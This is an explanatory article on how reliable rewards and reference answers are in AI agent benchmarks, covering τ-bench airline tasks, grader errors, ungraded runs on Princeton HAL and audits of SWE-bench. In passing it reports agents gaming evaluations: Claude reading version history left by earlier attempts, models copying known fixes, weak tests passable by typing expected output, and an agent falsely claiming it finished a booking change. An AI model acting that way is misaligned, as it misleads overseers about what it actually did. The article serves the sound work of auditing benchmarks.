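# Measuring the reliability of rewards and ground truth in AI agent benchmarks

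## What produces an agent's benchmark score?

An agent benchmark is a set of tasks for measuring how well AI agents get things done on a computer. An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools to run code, click through a website or edit a database. Most earlier benchmarks for language models resembled exams, and a program compared each answer with a key. An agent leaves behind changed files, records or web pages, and someone has to work out from these whether it did the task. Benchmark developers turn that verdict into a number, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and publish the average over all tasks. A fault in any step leading to that average can make it wrong.

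*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025) is a widely used benchmark of this kind, built at Sierra, a company that makes customer-service agents. Its airline part has 50 tasks and a made-up database of 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The agent plays the service representative, a second language model plays the customer, and a written policy sets out what the airline allows. Its successor, *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), also includes the airline part.

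In one task from that successor, a customer with a basic-economy ticket asks to postpone the flights by two days. The policy bars flight changes on such tickets, so the task defines refusal as the correct outcome. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with a reference copy in which the booking is unchanged.

### From instruction to average

The chain starts with an instruction. In the airline task, the simulated customer receives it as a hidden script (who they are, what they want and what they would settle for), and the agent learns of the request only by talking to the customer. Yao and colleagues tried to write each script so that the policy allowed exactly one outcome, but they did not always succeed. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025), an audit and agent-design paper from Amazon, reports shop tasks that told the customer to pay "with the credit card" when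 the account held several. An agent that charges the wrong card in such a task fails because the instruction was ambiguous.

The score also depends on the environment, meaning the files, databases, websites or applications in which the agent acts, and on its initial state. Every attempt at the airline task should begin with the same bookings on the same simulated date. If earlier attempts leave changes behind, later ones start from a different state. The AI developer Anthropic reports in its guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* that its model Claude gained an unfair advantage on some internal coding tasks by reading the version history left by previous attempts.

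A language model by itself only produces text. The software around it, called the scaffold, gives it tools, runs it in a loop and ends the episode, so any score measures the model and scaffold together. In December 2025, Princeton HAL removed one scaffold's airline results from its leaderboard because the scaffold's file of worked examples contained tasks from the test (*TAU-bench Airline*).

The run then produces a trajectory, the recorded sequence of messages, actions and observations. In the airline task, the agent might look up the reservation, see the fare class, explain the rule and keep to it while the customer pleads. The customer is also a language model, and it can deviate from its script. Barres and colleagues reported that the simulated customer had an error rate of 40% in the shop tasks, and a critical error rate of 12%. Yao and colleagues sampled failed airline runs and attributed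 at most about 4% of the failures to the customer. The two figures are compatible because they measure different things in different domains, and many customer errors do not change the outcome.

Graders check the final state, meaning what remains when the run ends, because an agent's own account of its work is poor evidence. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* opens with a travel agent that tells a hotel guest it has added a quiet-room request while the field in the booking is still empty. But the final state doesn't always show policy violations. Yao and colleagues concede that an agent may violate the policy by making a change before getting the customer's explicit consent and still leave a database identical to the reference.

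The grader, which many papers call a verifier, is the program, model or person that turns the run into a reward. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* reports that in the airline task, the model noticed that the policy let basic-economy passengers change cabin and let passengers in other cabins change flights. The model proposed upgrading the ticket and then moving the flights, so the customer would pay more but get the dates he wanted. The benchmark recorded a failure. Anthropic has an interest in defending its own model, but the policy sentence it quotes does permit the upgrade. If that reading is right, the verdict was a false reject, which means the grader failed correct work. The opposite error, passing incorrect work, is called a false accept.

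The reward itself is the number that the grader assigns. In τ-bench it is a product of two parts, each 0 or 1:

reward = (final database matches the reference) × (messages contain the required information)

Because the component scores are multiplied, one faulty check can fail a run that passes all the others. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a τ²-bench customer who cancels two reservations and asks what the remaining flights cost. The flights cost $402 and $306, and the agent correctly reported a total of $708. It also completed all five expected actions, and the database matched the expected state. The run failed because the grader required the string "1628" in the reply.

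The last step is averaging. If an agent attempts a task *n* times and succeeds *c* times, the task contributes *c/n*, and the score is the mean of these fractions over all tasks. The mean doesn't show how consistently an agent succeeds on each task. Microsoft ran each of 12 models 20 times on 507 business tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 37.91% and Kimi-K2.6 averaged 37.66%, but Opus succeeded in all 20 attempts on 13.81% of tasks and Kimi on only 3.16%.

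### What stands in for the truth

Strictly speaking, ground truth is whether the agent did the task. No program can check this directly, so benchmark authors supply a proxy.

The simplest graders compare the agent's reply with a reference answer, such as "708", and check either that the reply matches it exactly or that the reply contains it. This takes little compute, but exact matching can be too strict. On CORE-Bench, where agents reproduce published research results, Anthropic found grading that marked "96.12" wrong because the reference answer was "96.124991…". Checking only that the reply contains the answer can be too lenient, since an agent can pass by listing every possible answer.

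Programming benchmarks usually score an agent with unit tests, which are small programs that run the agent's code and check what it does. SWE-bench Verified uses reported bugs from public software projects and accepts a fix if the tests that failed before now pass and the other tests still pass. A fix can still be accepted if it contains a bug that none of the tests trigger.

The airline task's grader compares the final database state with an expected one. The agent can therefore reach the goal by any route, which suits conversations that vary from run to run, but the task's writers must foresee every acceptable end state. They did not foresee the upgraded ticket. A looser variant checks only chosen facts about the final state. In the telecom tasks of τ²-bench, for instance, the grader can check whether the customer's phone service is connected and ignore the rest of the database.

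Some requirements can't be checked from a database. Graders can assess them with a rubric, a written list of criteria that a person or a model marks one by one. Anthropic's sample rubric for a refund conversation includes whether the agent showed empathy and explained the resolution clearly. An expert or a language model can also read the run and judge it as a whole, without a list. Developers usually calibrate other graders against human judgment, though people are slow and expensive, and they disagree. In Im (2026), *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, two annotators labelled 120 airline and shop runs with the policy in front of them. They agreed on whether the agent had complied with the policy 65% of the time, and 74% after a meeting to align their criteria.

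Many benchmarks combine these methods. Microsoft's hotel task, for example, compares the whole database with a reference, then uses a model to check only whether the reply said that the room preference is subject to availability.

The people who write the stand-ins sometimes make mistakes. Cuadron and colleagues found a τ-bench airline task whose reference solution has the agent issue a $150 certificate for a delayed flight. The policy allows a certificate only after the customer has changed or cancelled the reservation, which this customer did not want to do, so an agent that followed the policy would fail. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists known grading or specification problems in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, the current version, includes corrections from outside audits.

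### Consistent and wrong

Measurement theory distinguishes reliability from validity, two properties that people conflate in everyday talk of a "reliable benchmark". Reliability means that measuring the same thing again gives the same result. Validity means that the score means what people take it to mean. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) calls validity the foundational criterion for any measurement system.

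The airline grader can be perfectly reliable and still wrong. If it checks the same saved database, with the upgraded ticket, a thousand times, it will return 0 every time because the program has no randomness. If the upgrade was legitimate, all those results are wrong, and repeating the comparison won't reveal the error because it is in the reference. Model graders can have the same problem. The one that Im tested on 2,160 runs repeated its own verdict 98.2% of the time but agreed with the database comparison on 56.2%.

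Reliability still matters because a grader that passes a piece of saved work on Monday and fails it on Tuesday has given at least one wrong reward. Consistency is therefore necessary for trustworthy rewards, but far from sufficient.

Yao and colleagues wrote that a reward of 1 might be necessary for a successful episode but not sufficient. The missing-consent case confirms that it isn't sufficient. The $708 answer, and probably the cabin upgrade, show that it isn't necessary either, because those runs earned 0 despite good outcomes.

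For agents it helps to split validity in two, as Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) do in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, the paper that introduced the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. *Task validity* holds when an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the capability that the task targets. *Outcome validity* holds when the evaluation result truly indicates whether the agent succeeded at the task. Put together, they give a chain of two equivalences:

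target capability ⇔ task success ⇔ positive evaluation result

A task lacks validity if it is impossible, so that a capable agent fails, or if it has a shortcut that lets an incapable agent succeed. Outcome validity fails when the grader accepts a wrong result or rejects a correct one. Zhu and colleagues assessed ten popular benchmarks and found problems with task validity in seven and with outcome validity in seven.

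The two are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. Consider an agent that does nothing. When an airline customer's request should be refused, the agent never replies and the booking stays unchanged, so the database matches the reference and the reward is 1. Zhu and colleagues found that such an agent passes 38% of the original airline tasks, compared with 35% for an agent built on GPT-4o. They present this as a failure of task validity, since the agent passed without any knowledge of ticketing rules, but elsewhere in the paper they also count it against the outcome checks. Both readings are defensible, and the choice between them depends on how the task is defined. If the task is to leave the booking alone, the agent succeeded and the task is badly designed, but if the task is to refuse the customer properly, the agent failed and the grader wrongly passed it.

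### Three quantities to measure

Validity is hard to observe directly because checking it requires a better source of truth than the grader. Three more modest quantities are measurable.

The *checkable share* is the fraction of tasks, or of runs, whose outcome someone can decide from the available evidence. The two fractions can differ because a checkable task can have uncheckable runs. The airline task is checkable in principle, since it has a reference and a database, but a run of it is uncheckable if the software crashed before saving the final state. Nobody can confirm the reward for an uncheckable run, even if it is correct.

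*Consistency of rewards* can be measured in two ways. Re-grading scores the same saved work again, so any difference comes from the grader. Re-running has the agent attempt the task again, so the agent, the simulated customer and the environment can vary as well as the grader. If a benchmark reports only the variation between re-runs, readers cannot tell whether the agent or the grader is inconsistent.

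The third quantity counts *violations of invariants*. An invariant is a property of the environment or the evaluation that must hold in every valid run. For the airline, the invariants would include that every attempt starts from the same database, that only permitted actions by the agent and customer change it, and that the agent cannot read the reference. Microsoft's engineers point out that judging by final state works only if the benchmark controls the starting point and every way the state can change. Otherwise, something other than the agent's actions may have produced the matching database.

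These measurements matter because companies use the scores to decide whether to release an agent or switch to a new model. Anthropic says teams with good evaluations can make that decision in days, while others face weeks of testing. Errors can make a score too low or too high. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, then 95% after Anthropic fixed the grading faults and used a less restrictive scaffold. In a safety assessment, an underestimate of that size would be more worrying than an overestimate, since an assessor could conclude that a model lacks an ability it has. Overestimates also occur in safety assessments. Zhu and colleagues found that CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can break into websites, overstated performance by 32.5% because it credited one type of attack whenever a certain command appeared in the database log, even if the command had never run.

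Grader errors matter even more in training, because in reinforcement learning developers use the reward to adjust the model, making rewarded behaviour more likely. A model trained with the airline grader would earn full reward for ignoring the basic-economy customer and none for finding him a permitted way to change his flights.

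## How much of a benchmark can be checked at all?

People use "checkable" to describe three different fractions of a benchmark. A developer may mean the share of tasks that come with working checks, a leaderboard operator may mean how often the grader ran, and an auditor may mean how often the saved files are enough to establish what happened. Any of these fractions can be high while another is low.

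| Measure | Numerator | Denominator | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable share of tasks | tasks with a working check | all tasks in the benchmark | 26 of 50 airline tasks in τ-bench (52%) |
| Graded fraction | runs on which the grader ran | all runs that began | 51% of one scaffold's airline runs |
| Checkable share of runs | runs whose saved evidence decides the outcome | all completed runs under review | 41 of 82 runs on AndroidWorld (50%) |

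The share that can be checked is near one half in all three examples, for unrelated reasons. In the airline benchmark, some tasks are faulty, and Princeton HAL's curated version leaves out the 24 with known problems and keeps the other 26. The scaffold in the second row often stopped without triggering the grader. On AndroidWorld, a benchmark of tasks on a simulated phone, every run received a verdict, but for half of them the saved files contain too little to confirm it.

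Developers need to choose the denominator of the graded fraction as carefully as the numerator. If they count only the runs that finished, they leave crashed runs out of both, and the fraction can reach 100% however often the software fails.

### A range instead of a score

Gao and Zhou (2026), in *Can Agent Benchmarks Support Their Scores?*, propose a way to report a score together with the checkable share of runs. They take completed runs and leave the tasks, agents, environments and graders unchanged. For each task, they write a checklist of what the stored files would have to show if the benchmark's own claim of success were true. They fix the checklist before scoring so nobody can choose the evidence to suit the recorded reward. They then check each run's files against it and label the run *pass* if the files support the claim, *fail* if they contradict it and *unknown* if they are insufficient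 to decide.

Let P, F and U be the numbers of runs with each label, and N their sum. If every unknown run was really a failure, the success rate is P/N. If every unknown run was a success, the rate is (P + U)/N. Provided the pass and fail labels are right, the truth lies somewhere between:

P/N ≤ true success rate ≤ (P + U)/N

The width of this range is U/N, the share of unknown runs.

For AndroidWorld, for example, Gao and Zhou give percentages that are consistent with 13 passes, 28 fails and 41 unknowns across 82 runs (41 tasks, each run with two agents). Counting the unknowns as fails gives a lower bound of 13/82, or 15.9%, and counting them as passes gives an upper bound of 54/82, or 65.9%. The benchmark's own reported success rate was 61.0%, or 50/82.

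| Benchmark | Kind of task | Reported score | Range supported by evidence | Unknown runs | Conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | phone apps | 61.0% | 15.9% to 65.9% | 50.0% | 2 |
| AgentDojo | useful work under attack | 80.7% | 63.7% to 80.3% | 16.7% | 4 |
| τ³-bench, shop tasks | customer service | 77.0% | 70.7% to 71.0% | 0.3% | 24 |
| MiniWoB | very small web tasks | 40.0% | 39.3% to 39.3% | 0.0% | 2 |
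| AppWorld | apps operated through code | 73.3% | 73.3% to 73.3% | 0.0% | 0 |

AndroidWorld's reported score lies inside its range, so the released files do not refute it, but they give it little support. Only 13 runs have evidence of success, and the evidence conflicts with the recorded verdict in only two runs, so at least 35 of the 50 recorded successes are unknown. These successes may well be genuine, because AndroidWorld's grader inspects the phone's state directly. However, the released files do not include the phone's final state, so readers cannot check the grader's verdicts on these runs.

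The shop tasks have the opposite problem. Almost nothing is unknown, and the reported 77.0% is above the top of the range, so it is too high however the unknowns are resolved. Gao and Zhou found that the grader could accept runs in which a required action had failed or the data were inconsistent. MiniWoB's score is also too high, by less than a point. AgentDojo, which tests whether planted instructions can divert an agent from its job, has milder forms of both problems. Many runs lack a saved final state, and some checks omit requirements stated in the task's text.

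AppWorld does best because its range shrinks to a single point equal to the reported score. This is good evidence that its runs did what the benchmark counts as success. It is weaker evidence that the benchmark counts the right things, because the checklists follow each benchmark's own claim, and Gao and Zhou found blind spots in AppWorld's checks when they applied stricter ones. A confirmed outcome also doesn't show how the agent reached it. *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (2026) treats that as a separate audit of whether the information the agent gathered supported the result.

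*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) traces this arithmetic to the economist Charles Manski's 1989 work on surveys with missing answers. If a researcher assumes nothing about why outcomes are missing, the range is exactly as wide as the missing share. Gao (2026) uses the same formula in *AGENTEVAL*, a system for assessing agents by their evidence, and warns that the range is not a confidence interval. A confidence interval narrows as the number of runs grows, but with half the outcomes unknown, this range would be just as wide for 8,200 phone runs as it is for 82. Having only 41 tasks adds ordinary sampling error to this uncertainty.

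Dropping the unknown runs and scoring the rest gives AndroidWorld a success rate of 13/41, or 32%. That is a fair estimate only if the unknown runs succeeded about as often as the others, an assumption statisticians call "missing at random". The assumption looks wrong here, because AndroidWorld's own grader passed at least 35 of the 41 unknown runs and at most 15 of the 41 that the evidence could decide. Part of the reason is probably that an auditor can establish a failure from one broken requirement, even if other files are missing, but needs evidence for every requirement to establish a success. Missing files therefore leave successes undecided more often than failures. Gao reports the rate among decided runs together with its coverage, the fraction of runs decided, so that readers can see the share of runs left out.

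Gao's own experiment also shows that "unknown" can have more than one cause. Of 32 runs, 30 finished, of which 23 passed, 2 failed and 5 stayed unknown. The pass rate is therefore 76.7% if the unknowns are counted as failures and 93.3% if they are counted as passes. The files for those five runs were complete, but the agent lacked a trusted answer to a question about its task, and the rules did not settle what it should have done without one. Such runs may have no hidden true result for the range to enclose, so Gao calls the range label accounting. Gao lists the two unfinished runs, which ended in a software conflict, separately. Counting them as unknown would have widened the range to 71.9% to 93.8%.

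Benchmarks can address missing evidence by keeping better records. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) tested how much such records matter by withholding screenshots from two AI judges, Codex and Claude. Codex changed 12 verdicts and Claude 13, and each caught only about half as many of the grader's false rejects as it had with screenshots. The paper recommends releasing actions, observations, screenshots, tool inputs and outputs, timestamps and state changes along with the scores. Fewer records may be enough for agents that work through software interfaces. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026), fixed rules determine every verdict from the final databases, the call log and the agent's messages, so anyone with those three can regrade a stored run.

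### The scaffold that was graded half the time

Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) was built partly to remove common bugs from agent evaluation. Its makers tested it on 21,730 runs, according to the paper *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. On the airline tasks, they ran the same models with two scaffolds: Tool-Calling, which is specific to this benchmark, and the Generalist, their general-purpose agent. The Generalist did far worse. In HAL's airline table, for example, OpenAI's o4-mini High scored 56% with Tool-Calling and 18% with the Generalist. A reader could easily have concluded that a general-purpose agent does much worse on specialised work.

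*Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) explains that the grader often never ran. τ-bench calculates a reward only when an episode formally ends, which happens if the agent calls a tool that closes the conversation, such as the transfer to a human representative, or if the simulated customer replies with a stop signal. The Generalist works through its own loop, sends the customer one closing message and exits. The customer, not expecting this message, usually does not reply with the stop signal. Without that signal, τ-bench never compares the database with the reference, and the leaderboard's software stores a reward of 0.

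98% of the Tool-Calling runs were graded, compared with 51% of the Generalist runs. The ungraded runs ended after a median of nine actions, so they had not hit a time limit. The published results did not distinguish them from other failures.

Liu identified these runs from a side effect of grading. To build the reference state, the grader replays the reference solution in the agent's own environment, which leaves a copy of the solution's actions in the saved record. If a record has neither this copy nor a positive reward, the run was never graded. Liu's first version of this test checked only the end of each record and missed 73 graded Generalist runs. Liu later posted a correction.

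Liu graded the missing runs from the saved records by replaying the agent's actions through the version of τ-bench that HAL specifies and applying the benchmark's own rule, without running any agent again. The comparison covers nine models and the 41 tasks whose reference solution reads or changes the database. The Generalist's accuracy rose from 30% to 43% and Tool-Calling's barely changed, so the two tied instead of differing by the published 13 points. With o4-mini, the Generalist rose from 18% to 38%, compared with 41% for Tool-Calling. With GPT-5, it rose from 34% to 43%, compared with 44%.

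The new figure of 43% is still not a measure of skill, because most of the gain comes from tasks whose reference solution only reads the database. A run passes those tasks if the agent leaves the data unchanged. Tool-Calling had always benefited from the same leniency, so grading every run makes the comparison fairer but doesn't make the benchmark stricter. On tasks that require a change to the database, the Generalist's score rose less, from 28% to 33%. On these tasks, 23 previously ungraded runs passed. In each one, the agent had made the required change itself, but the run had been recorded as a failure.

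After the correction, the Generalist still trails for seven of the nine models, compared with eight before. Most of the gaps are only a few points, too small to distinguish from chance with 40 to 82 runs per model. The scaffolds also differ in other ways, such as the number of steps they allow. The evidence no longer supports a large, general disadvantage for generalist scaffolds.

Liu reported the problem on September 3, 2026, along with two others in the same archive. On October 7 a HAL maintainer replied that the team had reproduced all three and added notes to the leaderboard. The airline page now describes the Generalist's scores as a lower bound, not directly comparable with Tool-Calling's. "Lower bound" is correct because storing every ungraded run as 0 makes the score P/N. The published numbers and the archive are unchanged, so people who copied a score or downloaded the data earlier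 will not see the warning.

Liu mainly proposes printing the graded fraction beside every score. From "Accuracy 30%, graded 51%", a reader could have worked out that the true figure was anywhere from 30% to about 79%. HAL had kept the evidence, so an outsider could repair the comparison. In AndroidWorld, by contrast, the grader ran every time but the evidence was missing afterwards.

How an episode ends can also affect the score by design. For AndroidWorld, *Improving Proficiency and Efficiency of Android GUI Agents via Self-Generating Tool Actions* (2026) counts a success only if the agent ends the episode itself. An agent that finishes the job but runs out of steps before stopping gets no credit. The rule is defensible because a user needs to know when the work is done, and the paper states it openly.

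### Where failed runs go

HAL's stored zeros are one way to treat a run without a proper result. Another is to leave it out of the average. Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026), in *Rollout Cards*, read the code of 50 popular repositories for evaluating or training models, to see what happens when an agent crashes, a run times out or a grader returns something unreadable. None of the 50 reports the number of failed or skipped runs beside the headline score. By the paper's count, 11 absorb serious failures into the score, 31 drop failures with no visible counter, and 9 log them somewhere else. (The counts add up to 51 because one repository treats two of its tests differently.)

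Benchmarks and agent tools differ in how they treat runs that don't finish. The benchmark code of aider, a programming assistant, scores a crashed run the same as a wrong answer. WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, logs the error and leaves the run out of the average. SWE-agent, a scaffold for fixing software bugs, can remove a run from its file of submissions after stopping it for reaching a cost limit.

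Counting a crash as a failure may blame the agent for a fault in the test machinery. Leaving crashes out favours an agent that crashes on hard tasks, because its average then covers mainly the easy ones. OpenAI's published code for SimpleQA, a test of factual questions, is an extreme case. It labels any grade it cannot parse "not attempted" and calculates accuracy only over attempted questions, so a model that hedges whenever it is unsure can look arbitrarily accurate.

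Masters and colleagues measured the effect of excluding tasks with no submitted fix, using two public sets of results from the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Both sets used the same version of GPT-4o, one with the SWE-agent scaffold and one with Agentless. SWE-agent produced no fix for 50 tasks, and Agentless for 4. If a missing fix counts as a failure, Agentless leads by 15.6 percentage points. If only submitted fixes count, SWE-agent's score rises by a ninth of its value and Agentless's by less than a hundredth, so the lead shrinks to 13.3 points.

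The first figure is more useful to someone who wants bugs fixed, because an agent that submits nothing has not helped. The second is more useful to a researcher comparing the quality of the fixes. The shift of 2.3 points does not change which scaffold is ahead, and changing the definition of success produced larger shifts in the paper, of up to 20.9 points. But a reader who sees only the final percentage cannot tell which rule produced it.

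The choice of how to score a run when its check fails also affects training. Verifiers, a library for reinforcement learning, gives a run a reward of 0 if the reward program crashes. It then compares each run with the average of its group, so one crash also changes the feedback on all the other runs in that group.

As a remedy, Masters and colleagues propose the rollout card, named after "rollout", a common word for a run. The card is a published bundle of the full record of each run, the rule that produced each score and a list of what that rule left out. They concede that it does not stop anyone from picking a flattering metric, but it lets other people apply a different rule to the same runs. Their survey is not a random sample, since they chose repositories by category and only took ones that calculate scores themselves.

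This kind of reporting can be simple. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) had each grading model carry out about 600 gradings. It reports how often each model returned an unusable grade, from never for three models to 49 times for Claude Haiku 4.5, and explains how the software asked again until it got a usable one. It also reports 51 other gradings that never produced a grade because the submission was too large for the grading model to take in. These 51 deserve more attention than the unusable grades, since very large submissions are unlikely to be typical.

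### Tasks that resist checking

A developer could raise all of these fractions by keeping only tasks that a program can check completely, but the scores would be less precise. With 26 airline tasks instead of 50, each task moves the score by almost four points instead of two. A more serious problem is that the tasks dropped for being hard to check are unlikely to be a random selection, and they could include the work that users most want to hand over. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), on agents that operate a computer through its screen, explains that checking programs become hard to write and validate when correctness depends on content, presentation or the state of a particular application. Much office work fits that description, including most reports and slide decks. Arize, which sells software for evaluating AI systems, describes recent agent benchmarks as trading realism against verifiability.

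A task does not have to be checkable as a whole to be worth including. *StructureClaw* (Qin, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on structural engineering, where a request leads to a model of the building, an analysis, various checks and a report. It splits each task into separate assertions that a program can test, for example that the agent produced a structural model, that the model's parts match those of a reference model one to one, and that the calculated responses agree with reference values. A run succeeds only if every required assertion holds.

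Their results also show how a partial check can mislead. When the agents had only generic instructions, 87.0% of 1,350 runs passed the check that a model existed, but only 25.0% matched the reference structure and 22.0% passed every check. Reporting the easiest check alone as the success rate would have overstated it by a factor of about four. Partial checks allow a benchmark to keep difficult work, but each should be named for what it tests.

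Checking part of a task can also reveal correct work that gets no credit under an all-or-nothing reward. In customer-service runs from a public benchmark, Gao checked the part of each request about returning goods and found ten runs in which the agent completed the return correctly but failed the task as a whole.

Qin and colleagues count missing evidence as a failure. This makes sense when producing the evidence is part of the job, such as when an engineer has to show the calculations, but "unknown" is a more accurate label if the benchmark's own software lost the file. The NorthCUA team uses an AI agent to grade tasks that have no dedicated check. After a run, the grader inspects the files and applications, looks for more evidence where the outcome is unclear, and has to report its evidence and uncertainty with its judgment on each criterion. The grader also makes errors, but readers can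 see which criteria it could not settle.

Reporting unknowns explicitly also makes agents harder to rank. Without further assumptions, a reader can rank two agents only if the lower bound of one is above the upper bound of the other, which will rarely happen when the ranges are 50 points wide. Missing evidence also raises the upper bound, so a developer who quotes the top of the range benefits from saving less evidence. A sensible compromise is to publish one score for the tasks that a program can check completely and a separate range for the rest. Judging agents on the second group by the lower bound would give developers a reason to keep better records.

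## How often are the tasks and reference answers wrong?

Even when a run leaves complete records and reaches the grader on time, the reward can be wrong because the task is faulty. To find such tasks, auditors compare what the instruction asks for, what the environment provides, what the reference solution does and what the tests accept. Many defects are mismatches between two of these, so a reviewer who reads only one will miss the problem.

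### Six kinds of defect

Some tasks are impossible. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (Yao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) describes a command-line task that every agent fails because its tests need a reference program that the setup never creates. The score alone doesn't show whether a task was impossible or the agent simply failed it, which is partly why *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* re-examined 150 public runs.

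Other tasks have *missing requirements*, meaning the tests check for something the instruction leaves out. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example from SymPy, a mathematics library. The library's programmers had fixed three faults in one function with a single change. The task description covers only one, but the tests cover all three, so models often fixed the described fault and still failed the tests.

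Some tasks have *misleading instructions*. For example, the instruction for one of ScienceAgentBench's 102 scientific data analysis tasks names a data file that the reference solution does not use. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* that several rounds of human review had missed this mismatch.

*Wrong references* include the airline solution that issues a certificate against the policy. Some wrong references are hard to distinguish from incomplete instructions. In BIXBench, a bioinformatics benchmark, one task asks for all genes whose activity differs significantly between two groups, but the reference program first discards two samples that the instruction never mentions. If there was a good scientific reason to discard them, the instruction is incomplete; otherwise, the reference is wrong. Tu and colleagues classify such cases as instruction errors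 by default. Other auditors may do the opposite, so counts by class are hard to compare between audits.

*Tests that are too strict* reject correct work over details that don't matter. One SWE-bench Verified task concerns Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The task's tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but that name isn't in the task description, so the tests crash on a working solution that uses any other name.

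*Tests that are too weak* accept work that does not complete the task. Yao, Pang and colleagues describe a task in which an agent must write a script that generates a report from repaired configuration files. The tests check that the report contains the expected lines but never run the script, so an agent could pass by typing those lines into the report by hand.

Weak tests raise scores, while the other defects usually lower them. A benchmark with both can therefore produce a plausible average score while giving the wrong reward on many tasks.

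### Three audits of the SWE-bench family

SWE-bench and its successors have the best-documented history of repeated audits. The original benchmark drew on 12 Python projects and used tests written by the projects' own programmers. The programmers wrote these tests to check a particular change, often after a long discussion that the agent never sees, and had no reason to allow for other solutions.

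OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes the first large screening, in which 93 software developers examined 1,699 randomly drawn tasks. Three developers independently rated each task from 0 to 3 on how incomplete its description was and how likely its tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI discarded a task if any one developer gave it a 2 or higher on either measure. The process flagged 38.3% of tasks for their descriptions and 61.1% for their tests, and OpenAI discarded 68.3% overall. It released 500 of the roughly 540 remaining tasks as SWE-bench Verified.

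OpenAI conceded that this rule was probably too strict. If each of the three developers independently has a 10% chance of wrongly flagging a sound task, the rule discards 1 − 0.9³, or 27%, of the sound tasks. That loss is acceptable when the goal is a clean set of 500, but it makes 68.3% a poor estimate of how many original tasks were faulty. The screening seems to have removed unfair tasks. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one, and scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, which would not happen if the developers had only removed hard tasks.

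By February 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. Another team rechecked every problem the engineers flagged. OpenAI judged 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%) materially flawed. Its percentages imply that 49 had tests that were too strict, 26 had tests for functions that the description did not mention, and 7 had other faults. Because of these flaws, and because models had memorised some solutions, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder set from the data company Scale AI.

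It withdrew that recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks based on the instructions, the tests and models' attempts. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways. In one, AI agents that could run tests and inspect the code investigated each task, and a researcher made the final judgment. This found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five engineers reviewed each task and found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken overall.

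Models can pass some broken tasks. The best pass rate on the 731 tasks had reached 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. If 200 tasks are broken, 531 are sound, so at least 56 of the passes were on broken tasks. Using the engineers' count of broken tasks, at least 105 were. Weak tests probably explain some of these passes, and a model can also guess an unstated requirement. Other passes may come from copied solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* notes that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models took fixes from the projects' histories.

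### From a suspicious sample to a whole benchmark

The percentages from these audits are easy to misquote because the auditors chose the tasks in different ways.

| Audit | Choice of tasks | Reviewed in depth | Rejected | Share of those reviewed | Share of whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, 2024 | random | 1,699 | about 1,160 | 68.3% | about 68.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified, February 2026 | o3 often failed | 138 of 500 | 82 | 59.4% | at least 16.4% |
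| SWE-bench Pro, July 2026 | flagged by a filter | 286 of 731 | 200 or 249 | 69.9% or 87.1% | at least 27.4% or 34.1% |

The figure of 59.4% is not the defect rate of SWE-bench Verified. A strong model will often fail an unfair task, so a sample of its failures contains more unfair tasks than the benchmark as a whole. Let *r* be the unknown defect rate among the 362 tasks that OpenAI did not review in this audit. The overall rate is then

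(82 + 362*r*) / 500

This gives 16.4% if all the other tasks are sound, 20.0% if 5% of them are flawed, and 30.9% if 20% are.

Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own benchmark evaluations, estimated the error rate at 5% to 10%, partly because three people had screened each task in 2024. If OpenAI's judgments are right, the 82 tasks alone put the rate above that range. Epoch's page on the benchmark, *SWE-bench Verified*, now labels it "Flawed".

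The choice of sample also affects which defects an audit can find. Weak tests let models pass, so tasks with them seldom appear in a sample of failures, and neither of the two main classes of defect in the February audit concerns weak tests. *UTBoost* (2025) looked for them directly and found insufficient tests in 5.2% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, as cited in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026).

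To estimate *r*, an auditor could draw tasks at random from the 362. Suppose, as an invented example, that she draws 100 and finds 8 flawed. Her best estimate is 8%, but a different draw would have given a somewhat different number. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express that uncertainty. If *p* is the fraction found flawed, *n* the sample size and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, then

centre = (*p* + *z*²/2*n*) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

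half-width = *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

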